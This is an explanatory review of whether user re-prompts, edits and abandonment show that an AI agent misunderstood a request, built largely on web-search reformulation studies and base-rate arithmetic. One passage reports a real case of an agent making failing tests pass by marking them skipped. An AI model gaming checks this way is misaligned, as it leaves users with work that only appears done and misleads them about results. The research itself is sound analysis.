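# Re-prompts, edits and abandonment as evidence that an AI agent misunderstood its user

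## The signals and what they are meant to show

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or searching the web, and then reports back to the user. Users sometimes repeat or rephrase their requests, correct the agent, rewrite its output, stop it halfway or leave. Companies and researchers collect large numbers of records of this behaviour and often treat it as evidence that the agent misunderstood what the user wanted. Whether the behaviour supports that conclusion depends on what else could have caused it.

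In a constructed case, a user asks a coding agent to add the customer's name to the invoice export. The agent edits two files, runs the tests and reports that the export now includes the name. The user then writes, "Add the customer's name to the export, in the first column." A program that scans transcripts for repeated requests would flag this message, but there are at least six possible explanations for it.

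1. The agent misread the goal. It put the customer's name into the title of the exported file, and the user wanted it in the rows.
2. The agent read the goal correctly and executed it badly. The new column exists but is empty, because the code looks up the wrong field.
3. The request was underspecified. The user wanted the first column all along and did not say so, and the agent put the name in the last.
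4. The user changed their mind. Any column would have done until the user opened the file and found it awkward to read.
5. The message is a normal next step. The application has a second export, for monthly totals, and the user has moved on to that one.
6. Something outside the agent failed. The change is correct, but a broken dependency (a package of other people's code that the application needs) kept the new version from installing, so the user is still looking at the old file.

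Only the misread goal is strictly a misunderstanding, though one could argue that a good agent would have asked about the column. To tell the six apart, someone would have to open the file or ask the user, because the wording of the second message doesn't distinguish them.

Real transcripts contain the same ambiguity. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which concerns training models on user conversations, gives an example in which a user asks for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more that are creative, then for another 20. The last message is labeled "re-attempt without feedback". That may be right, but a satisfied user who wanted sixty ideas would have typed the same words. Users also form new requests as the work goes on. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) models the users of recorded coding sessions as holding a set of intents, each with conditions. For example, a user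 may raise an intent only after a test fails, or drop one after learning a new fact. A message that looks like a correction may therefore express a wish the user did not have when the agent acted.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 170 failed agent runs and assigned each a single root cause out of nine, which gives some idea of how the causes are distributed. A misread goal was the root cause in 13 runs. It accounted for 15.4% of the failed runs on a set of retail customer-service tasks, 9.1% and 6.7% in two mixed groups of tasks, and none of those on tasks that involved diagnosing faults in cloud services. Missing information in the request accounted for 21 runs, and misinterpreting a tool's output for 52. The count of 13 may be too high, because the paper defines the category as misinterpreting the user's goal but later describes it as forming the wrong plan from the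 correct intent, which is closer to bad execution. These are shares of failed runs, not of re-prompts, and in the retail tasks a language model played the customer.

### The signals

A re-prompt is a user message that asks again for something already requested, in the same or different words. In web search, the equivalent is a reformulation, a new query meant to get better results for the same need. Pushback is a wider term for any message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in what the agent has just done. An edit is a change the user makes by hand to the agent's work, including deletions. An interruption happens when the user stops the agent before it finishes its turn. A turn is one user message and everything the system does in response. In search, abandonment means leaving a results page without clicking, which people also do when the page has already answered them. With an agent,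 it means ending the session (a run of turns treated as one unit) without signalling the outcome.

Signals can occur together. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, includes one in which a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. A misreading is the natural explanation, because the agent was visibly doing a different task.

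These signals can also replace one another. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with a chatbot goes wrong. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. Others restarted the conversation, tried a different model, or fixed a poor answer by hand. Abandonment was especially common among the five inexperienced participants, some of whom had not known that they could give feedback. The same breakdown can appear in a log as a re-prompt, an edit or silence, depending on the person and how much time they have, so a low count of re-prompts is weak evidence that all went well.

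People who build tools on these signals often assign a fixed meaning to ambiguous ones. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector of dissatisfied users that treats the abrupt end of a session as an "explicit" signal and gives it the same full weight as a thumbs-down. Rephrasing and repetition count as implicit signals and weigh less. A user who got what they needed and left abruptly may therefore look exactly like one who complained. The codebook of Baumann and colleagues has a single label, "correction", for messages that supply missing context, clear up a misunderstanding, point out a factual error or change the requirements. A count of these corrections mixes misread goals with underspecified requests and changed minds. For whole sessions, the same team separates users who correct how the agent pursues a stable goal from users who change the goal, but this does not sort the individual messages.

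### Satisfaction, task success and intent failure

*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions with a simulated user, gives explicit corrections full weight because they assert that the agent "failed or misunderstood the request". That phrase covers both task failure and intent failure, which are distinct from each other and from user dissatisfaction. Satisfaction is how the user feels about the result, and a satisfaction label records that feeling, as given by the user or guessed by a judge. Task success is whether the result meets a standard independent of the user's feelings, such as a set of tests. Intent failure means that the agent acted on a wrong reading of what the user wanted, rather than reading it correctly and executing it badly.

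A user's satisfaction with a response does not always match its success. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google, points out that a correct response can frustrate a user who does not understand it, and that a plausible answer with a subtle mistake can please a user.

An agent can also meet the standard and miss the intent. In the constructed case, a test that checks for the customer's name anywhere in the export will pass when the name is in the file's title. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Reddit that looks similar. A user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent added a marker that makes the test program skip them. The tests no longer failed, but the user had gained nothing. The paper classes this as gaming the check. It may not be an intent failure,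 because the agent may have understood the request and taken the shortcut anyway. We can't tell from the user's account which happened.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *UXBench* that verbosity was the most common fault among the negative cases they selected from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. A user can be dissatisfied with a long answer even when the assistant understood their intent. The opposite case, a misreading that leaves the user content, is harder to document because the user has not noticed it. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate described failures. Across 23 kinds of failure, the more serious ones tended to be those that participants thought harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions about scenarios and do not measure what people notice at work. But if they are even roughly right, some of the worst failures will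 produce no re-prompt because the user will not notice them.

### Why anyone reads behaviour

The direct way to learn whether a user was satisfied is to ask, but few users answer. Hong and colleagues observe that rating a response does almost nothing to finish the task, and Nam and colleagues attribute the shortage of ratings at Google to people's unwillingness to interrupt their work. Poor design adds to the shortage. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined the feedback tools of 32 products and found many hard to discover, unclearly worded and of little evident value to the user.

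Fox, Karnawat and colleagues warned in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* that asking users for explicit feedback can alter the behavior researchers set out to observe. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, tried to limit this disturbance by showing a five-star scale only after the agent had stopped working, but only about 5% of interactions received a rating. Researchers can use outside judges instead, but Kim, Teevan and Craswell (2016) note in *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results* that even a trained assessor can hardly know exactly what a searcher wanted to find.

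Behavioural signals, by contrast, are plentiful and take no extra effort from the user. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, against 10,337 repeated and 4,773 rephrased requests, which they read as signs of dissatisfaction. That is more than 230 behavioural signals for every explicit one, but the larger number is useful only if repeats indicate dissatisfaction as dislikes do. The team calls action-based signals ambiguous. It found its rules by studying the turns around explicit dislikes, and then had a language model check the matches. Studying disliked answers shows how often dissatisfied users repeat themselves, but not how often a repeat comes from a dissatisfied user, and the two rates can differ greatly.

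### From a re-prompt to a probability

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that get flagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real failures, whether or not a signal flags them.

Raising a classifier's precision usually lowers its recall. Mittal and colleagues built a classifier to find reports of agent failures in Reddit posts and set its threshold to favour precision, which came out at 0.95, with recall at 0.66. About one in twenty of the posts it flagged was wrongly flagged, and it missed about a third of the failure reports. The true recall is probably lower, because 70 of the 95 test posts came from posts the classifier had already tagged, so the reports it overlooked had little chance of being counted. Re-prompts pose the same difficulty. A researcher can estimate their precision by inspecting only the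 turns that users complained about, but estimating recall also requires inspecting the turns that drew no complaint.

Write F for an intent failure and R for a re-prompt. The precision of re-prompts as a sign of intent failure is the probability of F given R, and Bayes' rule gives it as

P(F | R) = P(R | F) × P(F) / [P(R | F) × P(F) + P(R | not F) × P(not F)]

where P(F) is the base rate and P(R | F), the chance that a user re-prompts after an intent failure, is the recall. The remaining quantity, P(R | not F), is the chance of a re-prompt when the agent did not misread the goal. All the rival explanations in the export example enter the calculation there.

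Suppose that an agent misreads the user's intent in 5% of turns. This is roughly the rate implied by the retail tasks of Barke and colleagues, where 39 of 115 runs failed, 6 of them through a misread goal. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose also that users re-prompt after 60% of intent failures and after 12% of all other turns. In 1,000 turns, the 50 intent failures lead to 30 re-prompts and the 950 other turns lead to 114. Of the 144 re-prompts, 30 follow an intent failure, so the precision is about 21%. A re-prompt is informative, since it raises the probability of a misreading from 5% to 21%, but about four in five re-prompts are false alarms.

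Precision depends heavily on the base rate of misreadings. If users behave exactly as before, precision rises to 56% when the agent misreads one request in five and falls to about 5% when it misreads one in a hundred. Re-prompts therefore become a worse sign of misreading as an agent gets better at reading requests. A precision measured on one agent does not carry over to another without a fresh estimate of the base rate.

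The choice of target matters just as much. Suppose that 60 of the 114 other re-prompts follow tasks that the agent understood but did badly. Then 90 of the 144 re-prompts follow some kind of agent error, so their precision is 62.5% for "the agent got something wrong", against 21% for "the agent misunderstood". A study that validates re-prompts against general dissatisfaction may report a respectable precision, but a reader who takes that figure as the precision for misunderstanding will greatly overestimate how well re-prompts identify it.

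Web search is the place to begin because researchers there have long compared the same kinds of behaviour with independent evidence. Fox and colleagues compared it with searchers' own ratings. Joachims, Granka and colleagues compared it with manual judgments of relevance in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* and found clicks "informative but biased". A search is also far simpler than an agent session, with one query and one page of results, so it is easier to estimate the quantities in Bayes' rule and to tell the rival explanations apart.

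## Search logs labelled by judges: when a repeated query means dissatisfaction

A search log records what people typed, what they clicked and when, but not whether they found what they wanted. Analysts have often inferred this from clicks, counting a query as a success if the person opened a result and did no more searching for at least 30 seconds. In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) proposed looking at the next query as well. Their central claim is that a similar query within about five minutes implies dissatisfaction with the first set of results.

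In their example, a person types "la map" and wants a map of Louisiana. If the engine returns maps of Los Angeles, the person will probably soon type something like "Louisiana map". If the first page had shown Louisiana, the person would be more likely to pause than to search for a map again. The Los Angeles result is an intent failure in the strict sense, since the engine matched the abbreviation to the wrong place.

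### The five-minute rule

To see whether shared words and short gaps are informative, the team took one week of queries and paired each query with the same person's next one. They called a pair overlapping if the queries shared at least one word (ignoring words such as "the") and quick if they were no more than five minutes apart. In quick, overlapping pairs, the first query drew a long click, meaning one of 30 seconds or more, 30% less often than in pairs overall. In overlapping pairs more than five minutes apart, it did so 40% more often, presumably because someone who reads for a while and then searches for something related got some use out of the first page. Part of the 30% drop is automatic, because a person who searches again after ten seconds can't have spent 30 seconds on a result. But quick pairs with no shared word had 20% more long clicks than average, so speed alone does not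 explain the drop.

The team then turned the two cues into a rule that needs no training data to run:

similarity = words in common / words in the longer query

flag the pair if similarity ≥ 0.35 and the gap is at most 5 minutes

Two words count as common if at most two character edits turn one into the other, which allows for typing errors. The team set both thresholds by testing combinations on training data and keeping the most accurate. "La map" and "Louisiana map" have one word of two in common, so their similarity is at least 0.5 and the rule flags them. The rule misses rewordings that change too many words, such as "easy raspberry mousse" followed by "cool whip mousse", which Huang and Efthimiadis (2009) count as the same need in *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs*. Only one word of three matches, so the similarity is 0.33, just below the threshold.

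Word counting also produces false alarms. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" have four of five words in common, a similarity of 0.8, yet a traveller who has read the forecast and now wants a room has no complaint about the forecast. Hassan and colleagues dealt with such pairs by cutting queries into keywords before comparing them. For each pair of neighbouring words x and y they computed the pointwise mutual information,

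PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

where the probabilities come from counts of words and phrases on the web. The value is high when two words appear together much more often than chance would predict, as "new" and "york" do. Wherever it fell below 0.895, they cut the query. The two travel queries then consist mainly of "weather" and "new york city" on one side and "hotels" and "new york city" on the other, so half the keywords match instead of four fifths of the words. Keywords can match exactly, with a small spelling difference, or by closeness of meaning in WordNet, a database that links related English words. The classifier also receives the number of keywords that dropped out between the first query and the second, which gives it a way to notice that "weather" has gone.

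Human annotators marked which second queries were reformulations, and the simple rule agreed with them on 77.1% of pairs. Three classifiers did better. All three used the time gap and the similarity of the two results pages. Adding word and character overlap gave 82.9% accuracy, adding keywords gave 85.8%, and adding both gave 87.2%. These figures measure only how accurately each method spots reformulations. The paper does not report how often the simple rule alone finds a dissatisfied searcher, although later authors have tended to borrow the rule.

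### From rewording to dissatisfaction

To study satisfaction, the team sampled pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine's traffic during a week in mid-2011, leaving out identical queries. Annotators "re-enacted" each search by going through the results pages, the clicks and the surrounding queries, and decided whether the first query had satisfied the user. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The final sample had about 6,000 pairs.

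Counting any click as success gave 38.9% accuracy. Requiring the searcher to stay on a result for at least 50 seconds raised accuracy to 60.6%, the best of the click rules. The classifier that ignored clicks and used only the next query reached 79.2%, and one that combined clicks and the next query reached 84.2%.

The published error rates for the click rules imply that annotators had labelled about 59% of the queries dissatisfied. A program that labelled every query "dissatisfied" would therefore have been right about 59% of the time, and the best click rule beat that by less than two percentage points. On this sample, the next query was clearly more useful evidence than clicks.

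When the classifier that used only the next query flagged a searcher as dissatisfied, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time. Taken at face value, that would mean a reworded query almost proves that the first one failed.

### The base-rate correction

The precision of 97.6% depends on how many dissatisfied queries the test sample contained, and the published figures are enough to work that out. The classifier caught 68.41% of the dissatisfied queries and correctly passed 97.16% of the satisfied ones, and its overall accuracy was 79.17%. If d is the dissatisfied share,

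0.6841 × d + 0.9716 × (1 − d) = 0.7917

d = (0.9716 − 0.7917) / (0.9716 − 0.6841) ≈ 0.63

The share of queries that left users dissatisfied is 63% here and 59% for the click rules, which suggests that the team scored the methods on slightly different sets of queries. Out of 1,000 such queries, about 626 left users dissatisfied, and the classifier flagged 428 of them. It also flagged about 11 of the 374 that satisfied users, so 428 of its 439 flags were correct, which matches the published precision up to rounding.

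Now suppose the classifier makes errors at the same rates but only 20% of queries are dissatisfied. Of 1,000 queries, it flags 0.6841 × 200 ≈ 136.8 dissatisfied ones and 0.0284 × 800 ≈ 22.7 satisfied ones. Precision is 136.8 / 159.5, or about 86%. At a base rate of 10%, it flags 68.4 dissatisfied and 25.6 satisfied queries, and precision is about 73%.

This correction has a much worse effect on the classifier that also used clicks. That classifier caught 86.0% of dissatisfied queries but wrongly flagged 18.8% of satisfied ones, compared with 2.8% for the classifier without clicks.

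| Dissatisfied share of queries | Precision, next query only | Precision, next query and clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (test sample) | 97.6% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 91% | 66% |
| 20% | 86% | 53% |
| 10% | 73% | 34% |
| 5% | 56% | 19% |

At a 20% base rate, the ranking by accuracy also reverses, with 91% for the next query alone and 82% for the combination. A developer would adjust the combined classifier's threshold before using it on traffic with that base rate. Still, the combination came out ahead in the 2013 comparison partly because most queries in the sample had failed.

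*Towards a Better Understanding of Query Reformulation Behavior in Web Search* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) covers a month of everyday searches by 43 people in China, who explained after each query why they had reformulated or stopped. In sessions with at least two queries, they cited a lack of useful results for 20% to 30% of queries, depending on whether interest or a task had prompted the search. For another 7% to 11%, they had thought of a better query for the same intent. Most often they moved on because they had found enough. The 20% to 30% range probably understates dissatisfaction with queries that were followed by another, since it also includes the last query of each session, after which many people stop because they are done. Even so, 63% looks far too high for ordinary search. A share of 20% to 30% would put the classifier's precision at 86% to 91%.

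The correction assumes that the error rates carry over to ordinary traffic, which is somewhat uncertain because of how Hassan and colleagues built their sample. Positive cases were much rarer than negative ones, so the team kept every positive case and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives, but it is unclear whether "positive" meant dissatisfied or reformulated. If they balanced the sample by satisfaction, the error rates carry over and the correction holds. If they balanced it by reformulation, they inflated both the recall and the false-alarm rate, and precision in raw traffic would stay closer to 97.6%. But then more than a third of ordinary queries would have to be failures, because annotators judged that searchers were dissatisfied with 35% of even the unflagged queries. That is hard to reconcile with what the Chinese participants reported. The figures of 86% and 73% are best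 read as estimates for searchers who behave like those in the sample but fail less often.

The classifier's recall is weaker than its precision. It caught 68% of the queries that annotators had labelled dissatisfied, and it could score a query only if another one followed, which was true of 67% of queries in the week of logs. If dissatisfaction were equally common among the remaining third, the classifier would catch about 46% of all dissatisfied queries (0.67 × 0.68). The true figure may be lower, because the 67% includes follow-up queries typed hours or days later, while both queries in each annotated pair came from the same session, with no break of 30 minutes or more.

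### Judges who had seen the next query

The base-rate correction depends on the annotators' judgments being correct. But the annotators saw the next query before judging whether the first had satisfied the searcher, and the classifier used that same query to predict their judgment. If they took a rewording as a sign of failure, as most people would, the classifier's precision partly measures how well it detects rewording.

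Suppose 200 searchers reword a query. Of these, 120 were dissatisfied, and 80 had found something useful and wanted to go further. The annotators, who cannot ask them, mark 195 of the 200 as dissatisfied. A classifier that flags all 200 then has a precision of 97.5% when measured against the annotators' labels, but 60% when measured against the searchers' actual satisfaction. Using three annotators per pair does not help, because all three see the same misleading evidence.

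The definition of a reformulation adds to the circularity. Hassan and colleagues define it as a query that modifies an earlier one "in hope of retrieving better results", so anyone who applies the label has already decided that the searcher wanted better results. The team assigned the two questions to different people so that no one person's opinion would determine both answers, but both groups were interpreting the same pair of queries.

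The annotators used more than the next query. About a third of the queries they called dissatisfied had no successor that the classifier recognised as a rewording, so they must have had other grounds, such as poor results. Seeing the next query can still prevent mistakes. In one case from the paper, someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked a result and stayed for 36 seconds, which the 30-second click rule would count as a success. The searcher's next query was about a woman's death in a fatal accident in Greenfield. The page from the first search described an accident in 2010, but the searcher was almost certainly looking for one from the day before. Without the second query, an annotator would probably have wrongly marked the first as satisfied.

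So hiding the next query from judges makes their labels independent of the signal but less accurate, and showing it does the reverse. Any outside judge faces this trade-off, because they have to infer what the searcher wanted from the searcher's behaviour. Searchers don't have to infer this, and the same paper uses their own ratings for whole tasks, but its query-level results are based entirely on annotators' labels.

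Others have since applied the rule as if it measured dissatisfaction directly. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) evaluates a feature that asks searchers what they mean. It counts a searcher as dissatisfied if they leave a clicked result very quickly or enter a similar query within about five minutes. It reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used the feature than across the search engine as a whole. The feature may have helped, but the difference may also reflect the kind of person or query that leads to a clarifying question and an answer. Any false alarms the rule produces are also counted as dissatisfaction.

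### Similar queries from satisfied searchers

Hassan and colleagues found several awkward cases in the logs. One is the serial lookup, where every indicator suggests failure even though the searcher is getting what they asked for. For example, a person who wants to know the heights of several celebrities types "how tall is" followed by one name after another. With two-word names, three of the five words match each time, so the similarity is 0.6, and the queries come seconds apart. The person may not click on anything either, since the answer is at the top of the page.

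Searches for related needs cause the same problem at a slower pace. After "christmas crafts for kids", people often went on to queries such as "easy snowman christmas crafts". In the paper's interpretation, the first search had worked and the searchers carried on naturally. "Chiropractor" is harder to interpret, because people quickly followed it with "what is a chiropractor", "chiropractor salary", "chiropractor school" or the name of a city. The first page had evidently not given them what they needed, but the word could express at least four different needs, and no engine could have determined which one a given person had. In terms of the invoice example, these requests were underspecified rather than misread.

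*Learning to Personalize for Web Search Sessions* (2020) describes query reformulation as ambiguous, because users may reformulate when they are struggling to find anything or when they have found one part of what they need and are moving on to the next.

 The same paper treats such signals as noisy but still worth using to tailor results to a person.

Participants in the Chinese field study stated how each query related to the one before, which gives some idea of how often each case occurs. *Incorporating Query Reformulating Behavior into Web Search Evaluation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared their answers with the change in wording. When people only added words, 89% of the new queries were narrower versions of the old one. When they kept some words and replaced others, as in "Louisiana map" and "hotels in new york city", 43% of the new queries were a shift to a parallel topic,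 32% a narrower version and 15% the same request in other words. A narrower query can also be a repair, so the share of failures may be higher than 15%, but the wording alone often doesn't show whether the earlier search failed.

### Where one need ends and another begins

To call a query a second attempt, we first have to establish that it serves the same need as an earlier one. Klinkner and Jones (2011), in *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs*, a patent from their time at Yahoo, distinguish goals from missions. A goal is a single, discrete information need that leads to one or more queries. A mission is a larger need made up of related goals, such as planning a holiday, with separate goals for the hotel and the flight.

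The patent includes a session of 17 queries by one person over a night in April 2007, with eight goals in two missions: hiking near San Francisco and car maintenance. Nine of the queries return to a goal the person had already searched for. Applied to this session, the 2013 rule flags only two of the nine. It catches "batteries" followed 29 seconds later by "car batteries", and a hiking query that the person widened to the Bay Area after about four minutes. It misses the addition of "miles" to the name of a nature reserve because nearly eight minutes had passed, and it misses two other pairs because the queries are not similar enough. In the remaining four cases, the person had searched for something else in between, and the rule compares only neighbouring queries.

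None of the nine was clearly a complaint. Someone who adds "miles" to the name of a park has probably found the park and now wants to know the distance. The example shows both that the rule misses most returns to a goal and that a return can have an explanation other than dissatisfaction.

The time between queries is, on its own, a poor guide to whether a searcher has moved on to a new need. Huang and Efthimiadis report that in an earlier study, Jones and Klinkner identified reformulations correctly only 63% of the time using the best time cutoff, five minutes. Counting character edits between the queries gave 85%, and their best combination of features gave 87%. These results support Hassan and colleagues' decision to require similar wording as well as a short gap.

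Human judges also cannot always tell whether a query reformulates the one before it. Huang and Efthimiadis examined 9,091 pairs of consecutive queries from 100 users of the AOL search engine and judged 27.3% of the pairs to be reformulations. They could not settle cases such as "american airlines" followed by "delta airlines". The user might be comparing prices, which is one need, or looking up each airline separately, which is two. Of the 28 pairs that their software wrongly marked as reformulations, they considered 27 debatable.

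### The kind of rewording

Their software sorts reformulations into 13 types, and tells reformulations from new queries with a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 61.3%. They ran it over about 36 million AOL queries and compared what people had clicked before and after each type of change. People who corrected their spelling or wrote out an acronym had often clicked on nothing the first time. People who removed words, reordered them or substituted related ones had clicked more often, which suggests that they were refining a search whose first results were at least partly relevant.

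The types of reformulation also differ in whose mistake, if any, they correct, and a single count would hide this. Searchers corrected their spelling after a median of 22 seconds, often without clicking on any result, so they were probably dissatisfied, but the mistake was their own. Writing out an acronym is closer to the "la map" case, where the engine may have picked the wrong meaning. Shortening a phrase to an acronym often led back to the same website, and the authors suspect people were using the acronym as a shortcut to a page they already knew.

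The AOL logs contained 14.9 million exact repeats of a query, more than four times the number of detected reformulations. People who had clicked on a result the first time were about ten times as likely to click after the repeat as not to, probably because they were returning to something they had found before. The median gap was one second, so some repeats may have come from software. Hassan and colleagues excluded identical queries, so their precision figures do not apply to exact repeats.

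### When the world changes

A query can also start to fail because searchers begin to want something else from it, even if the engine and the wording stay the same. *Modelling and Detecting Changes in User Satisfaction* (Kiseleva, Crestan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the query "flawless". For most of 2013, people who typed it were probably looking for a film. Beyoncé released a song of that name late in the year, and by December the results that had suited most searchers in September no longer did. Many now wanted the song, and they began to add "beyonce" when the results did not show it.

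The team built a detector for such shifts. For each query, it estimates how often people add a particular word during one month and during the following two weeks, and flags the change if the difference exceeds a statistical threshold. The team ran it on more than 60 million log entries from September 2013 to February 2014 and asked annotators whether each added word made sense as a sign of changed interest. The annotators said it did in 98% of cases when between 1,000 and 1,300 people had made the same change, and in 66% when fewer than 100 had. Accuracy did not rise steadily between those two groups.

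A thousand people changing a query in the same way is much stronger evidence than one person's second query, because people who are looking up a series of things or have changed their minds rarely all switch to the same new word at once. Even large numbers can mislead, though. More than 200 apparent users added "agnes corky" to "aol mailbox sign in", but they made only one click between them, on a site whose name contained "seotest". The team concluded that someone had simulated the traffic. The team's annotators judged only whether a shift was plausible, not whether any individual searcher had been dissatisfied, so the 98% does not measure the same thing as the 97.6% of Hassan and colleagues.

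### Metrics that take reformulation into account

Later work treats reformulation as one input among several. Search companies often test a new ranking by having people rate how useful each result is, then using a formula to estimate from those ratings how satisfied a typical reader would be. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) reviews versions of these formulas for whole search sessions. One adds a parameter for the choice between reading further down the page and trying a new query. Others give more weight to recent queries, and in the study that introduced them, they correlated more strongly with user satisfaction than the other metrics compared.

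Chen, Liu and colleagues instead used the difference between a query and the previous one to interpret the new query's results. For example, someone who has just added a word is probably narrowing their search, and people who do this tend to look further down the page than those who have switched topic. Their metric uses the wording to assign probabilities to several possible intents, each with its own settings for how patiently people read and how readily a useful result satisfies them. A rewording thus helps to establish what the person wants now, without the assumption that the previous results were bad.

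The team tested this against searchers' own five-level ratings, which avoids relying on judges who have seen the next query. Information about reformulation raised the rank correlation between the best metric and the ratings from 0.45 to 0.49 on the field-study data, and from 0.62 to 0.63 on a second dataset. Knowing how a query changed helps a little in predicting satisfaction, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

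Researchers still use the next query as a signal now that many results pages open with an AI-written summary. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) predicts satisfaction with those summaries by combining the next query with how long people look at the summary, how they examine the other results and what they click.

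## Searchers' own ratings: struggling, exploring and differences between people

Searchers' own ratings are a cleaner test of whether repeated searching means failure than outside judges' ratings, which involve guesswork. Fox and colleagues collected searchers' ratings through a browser that also recorded what people did. *Beyond Clicks* reports that, in their study, a combination of clicks, time spent on the page and how people ended their sessions predicted satisfaction well.

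For *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric* (2011), Awadallah, Song and He used a browser plug-in that detected queries to Google, Bing and Yahoo and had participants rate their satisfaction at the end of each task. A task was a single information need that could take one query or several, and 218 people rated 7,628 of them. If participants kept to that definition, a second query within a task served the same need as the first, so it can't be explained by the person having moved on to something else.

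### Task length as a failure detector

*Beyond Clicks* reused these ratings and counted satisfied and dissatisfied tasks by the number of queries.

| Queries in the task | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,581 | 521 | 89.8% |
| 2 | 1,163 | 275 | 80.9% |
| 3 | 421 | 129 | 76.5% |
| 4 | 172 | 61 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 97 | 39 | 71.3% |

The chance of failure rises with every extra query, and the paper calls extra queries a strong indication that a task is difficult. But people were still satisfied with seven in ten of the tasks that took five queries.

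Suppose a program flags every task with more than one query as a failure. It flags 2,357 tasks, of which 504 failed, so its precision is 21%. The table contains 1,025 failures, so its recall is 49%. The other 521 failures had only one query, so no method that looks for a second query can find them. The failure rate was 13.7% across all tasks in the table, 21.4% for tasks with more than one query, and 10.2% for tasks with only one.

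A stricter threshold gains little precision and loses most of the recall. Flagging only tasks with three or more queries gives a precision of 25% and a recall of 22%. Flagging only the five-query tasks gives a precision of 29% and a recall of 4%. The table omits 169 tasks with more than five queries, but even if all of them had failed, the original detector would have a precision of only 27% and a recall of 56%.

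Much of the gap between these figures and the query-level classifier's 97.6% precision comes from the base rate. If 63% of tasks had failed, as 63% of the queries in the annotators' sample did, the same crude detector would have a precision of about 74%. The classifier also had more information, because it compared the wording of the two queries and used the time between them, and its labels came from annotators who had seen the second query. Measuring how much each of these differences contributes would require both ratings and annotations of the same searches.

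The ratings also cover whole tasks, while the annotators judged single queries. A person whose first query fails and whose second succeeds will probably rate the task as satisfying, even though the second query correctly indicated that the first had failed. The 21% therefore measures how often a repeated search ends badly and probably understates how often the first query failed. Wang, Song and colleagues address this gap in *Modeling Action-level Satisfaction for Search Task Satisfaction Prediction*, which criticises earlier models for ignoring how satisfaction with single actions and satisfaction with the task depend on each other.

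### Repeating and learning

The number of queries is a weak signal, so *Beyond Clicks* also compared successful and failed tasks with the same number of queries. Consecutive queries were more alike in the failed tasks, even when there were only two, and the difference was especially clear between the last two queries. The average gap between queries was 73 seconds in failed tasks and 91 seconds in successful ones. Both averages are far below the five-minute limit in the similarity rule, so the rule probably separates failure from success mostly by wording rather than by time.

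The paper attributes the difference in similarity to successful searchers learning from what they read. In one successful task of four queries, the person clicked a result after the third query, found the word "powerprep" on the page and used it in the last query. In a failed task of the same length, the person also clicked a few results but kept typing nearly the same words. This explanation rests on a handful of examples, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself.

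The "powerprep" example is also ambiguous. PowerPrep is practice software for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Elsewhere, the same paper treats the step from "best gre practice tests" to a query about this software as a related search with a different need, not a reformulation. People who learn as they search may change what they want as well as their wording. In that case, whether the second query counts as a reformulation of the first depends partly on the definition.

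### Struggling or exploring

Hassan, White and colleagues tried to distinguish two kinds of long search in *Struggling or Exploring?* (2014). People who explore are learning about a subject with several sides, and each query may cover a different one. People who struggle have difficulty finding the information they need, even if they eventually find it.

The team extracted sessions with at least three different queries on one subject from four weeks of Bing logs. Consecutive queries counted as being on the same subject if they came within ten minutes of each other and shared a word, a top-ten result or a website among the top ten. Crowd workers, rather than the searchers themselves, read the queries, clicks and times for 3,000 sessions and could open the results pages. They labelled 40% of the sessions as exploring, 36% as struggling and 23% as exploring with some struggle.

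Exploring sessions had 4.50 different queries on average and struggling sessions had 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. A count of queries also would not distinguish the two people in the paper's examples, who each typed four. One wanted to know whether tax software from H&R Block would work for more than one year, and mostly reworded the same question. The other went from career advice to articles about employment and then to what a resume is.

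Query wording did differ between the two kinds of session. Explorers dropped old words and added new ones, moving away from their first query, while strugglers stayed close to theirs. Explorers also clicked on more results per query later in the session. Fox and colleagues had found that clicking four or more results for one query indicated dissatisfaction, so heavy clicking, like heavy querying, can accompany either exploration or dissatisfaction.

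Like the annotators in *Beyond Clicks*, these judges had read the queries before labelling, and the paper acknowledges that a classifier trained on their labels could learn what mattered to the judges instead of what the searcher experienced. Most log studies of struggle have this weakness because, as *Feature Modulation to Improve Struggle Detection in Web Search* (2021) notes, third parties usually add the labels afterwards. The plug-in data show a similar pattern, but with searchers' own ratings, which no judge could have influenced. Struggling is not the same as failing, but the agreement makes it less likely that the judges created the pattern.

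Many struggling sessions ended well. The judges considered a little under half of them fully successful and only slightly more than 15% complete failures, with the rest in between. More than 75% of exploring sessions were fully successful.

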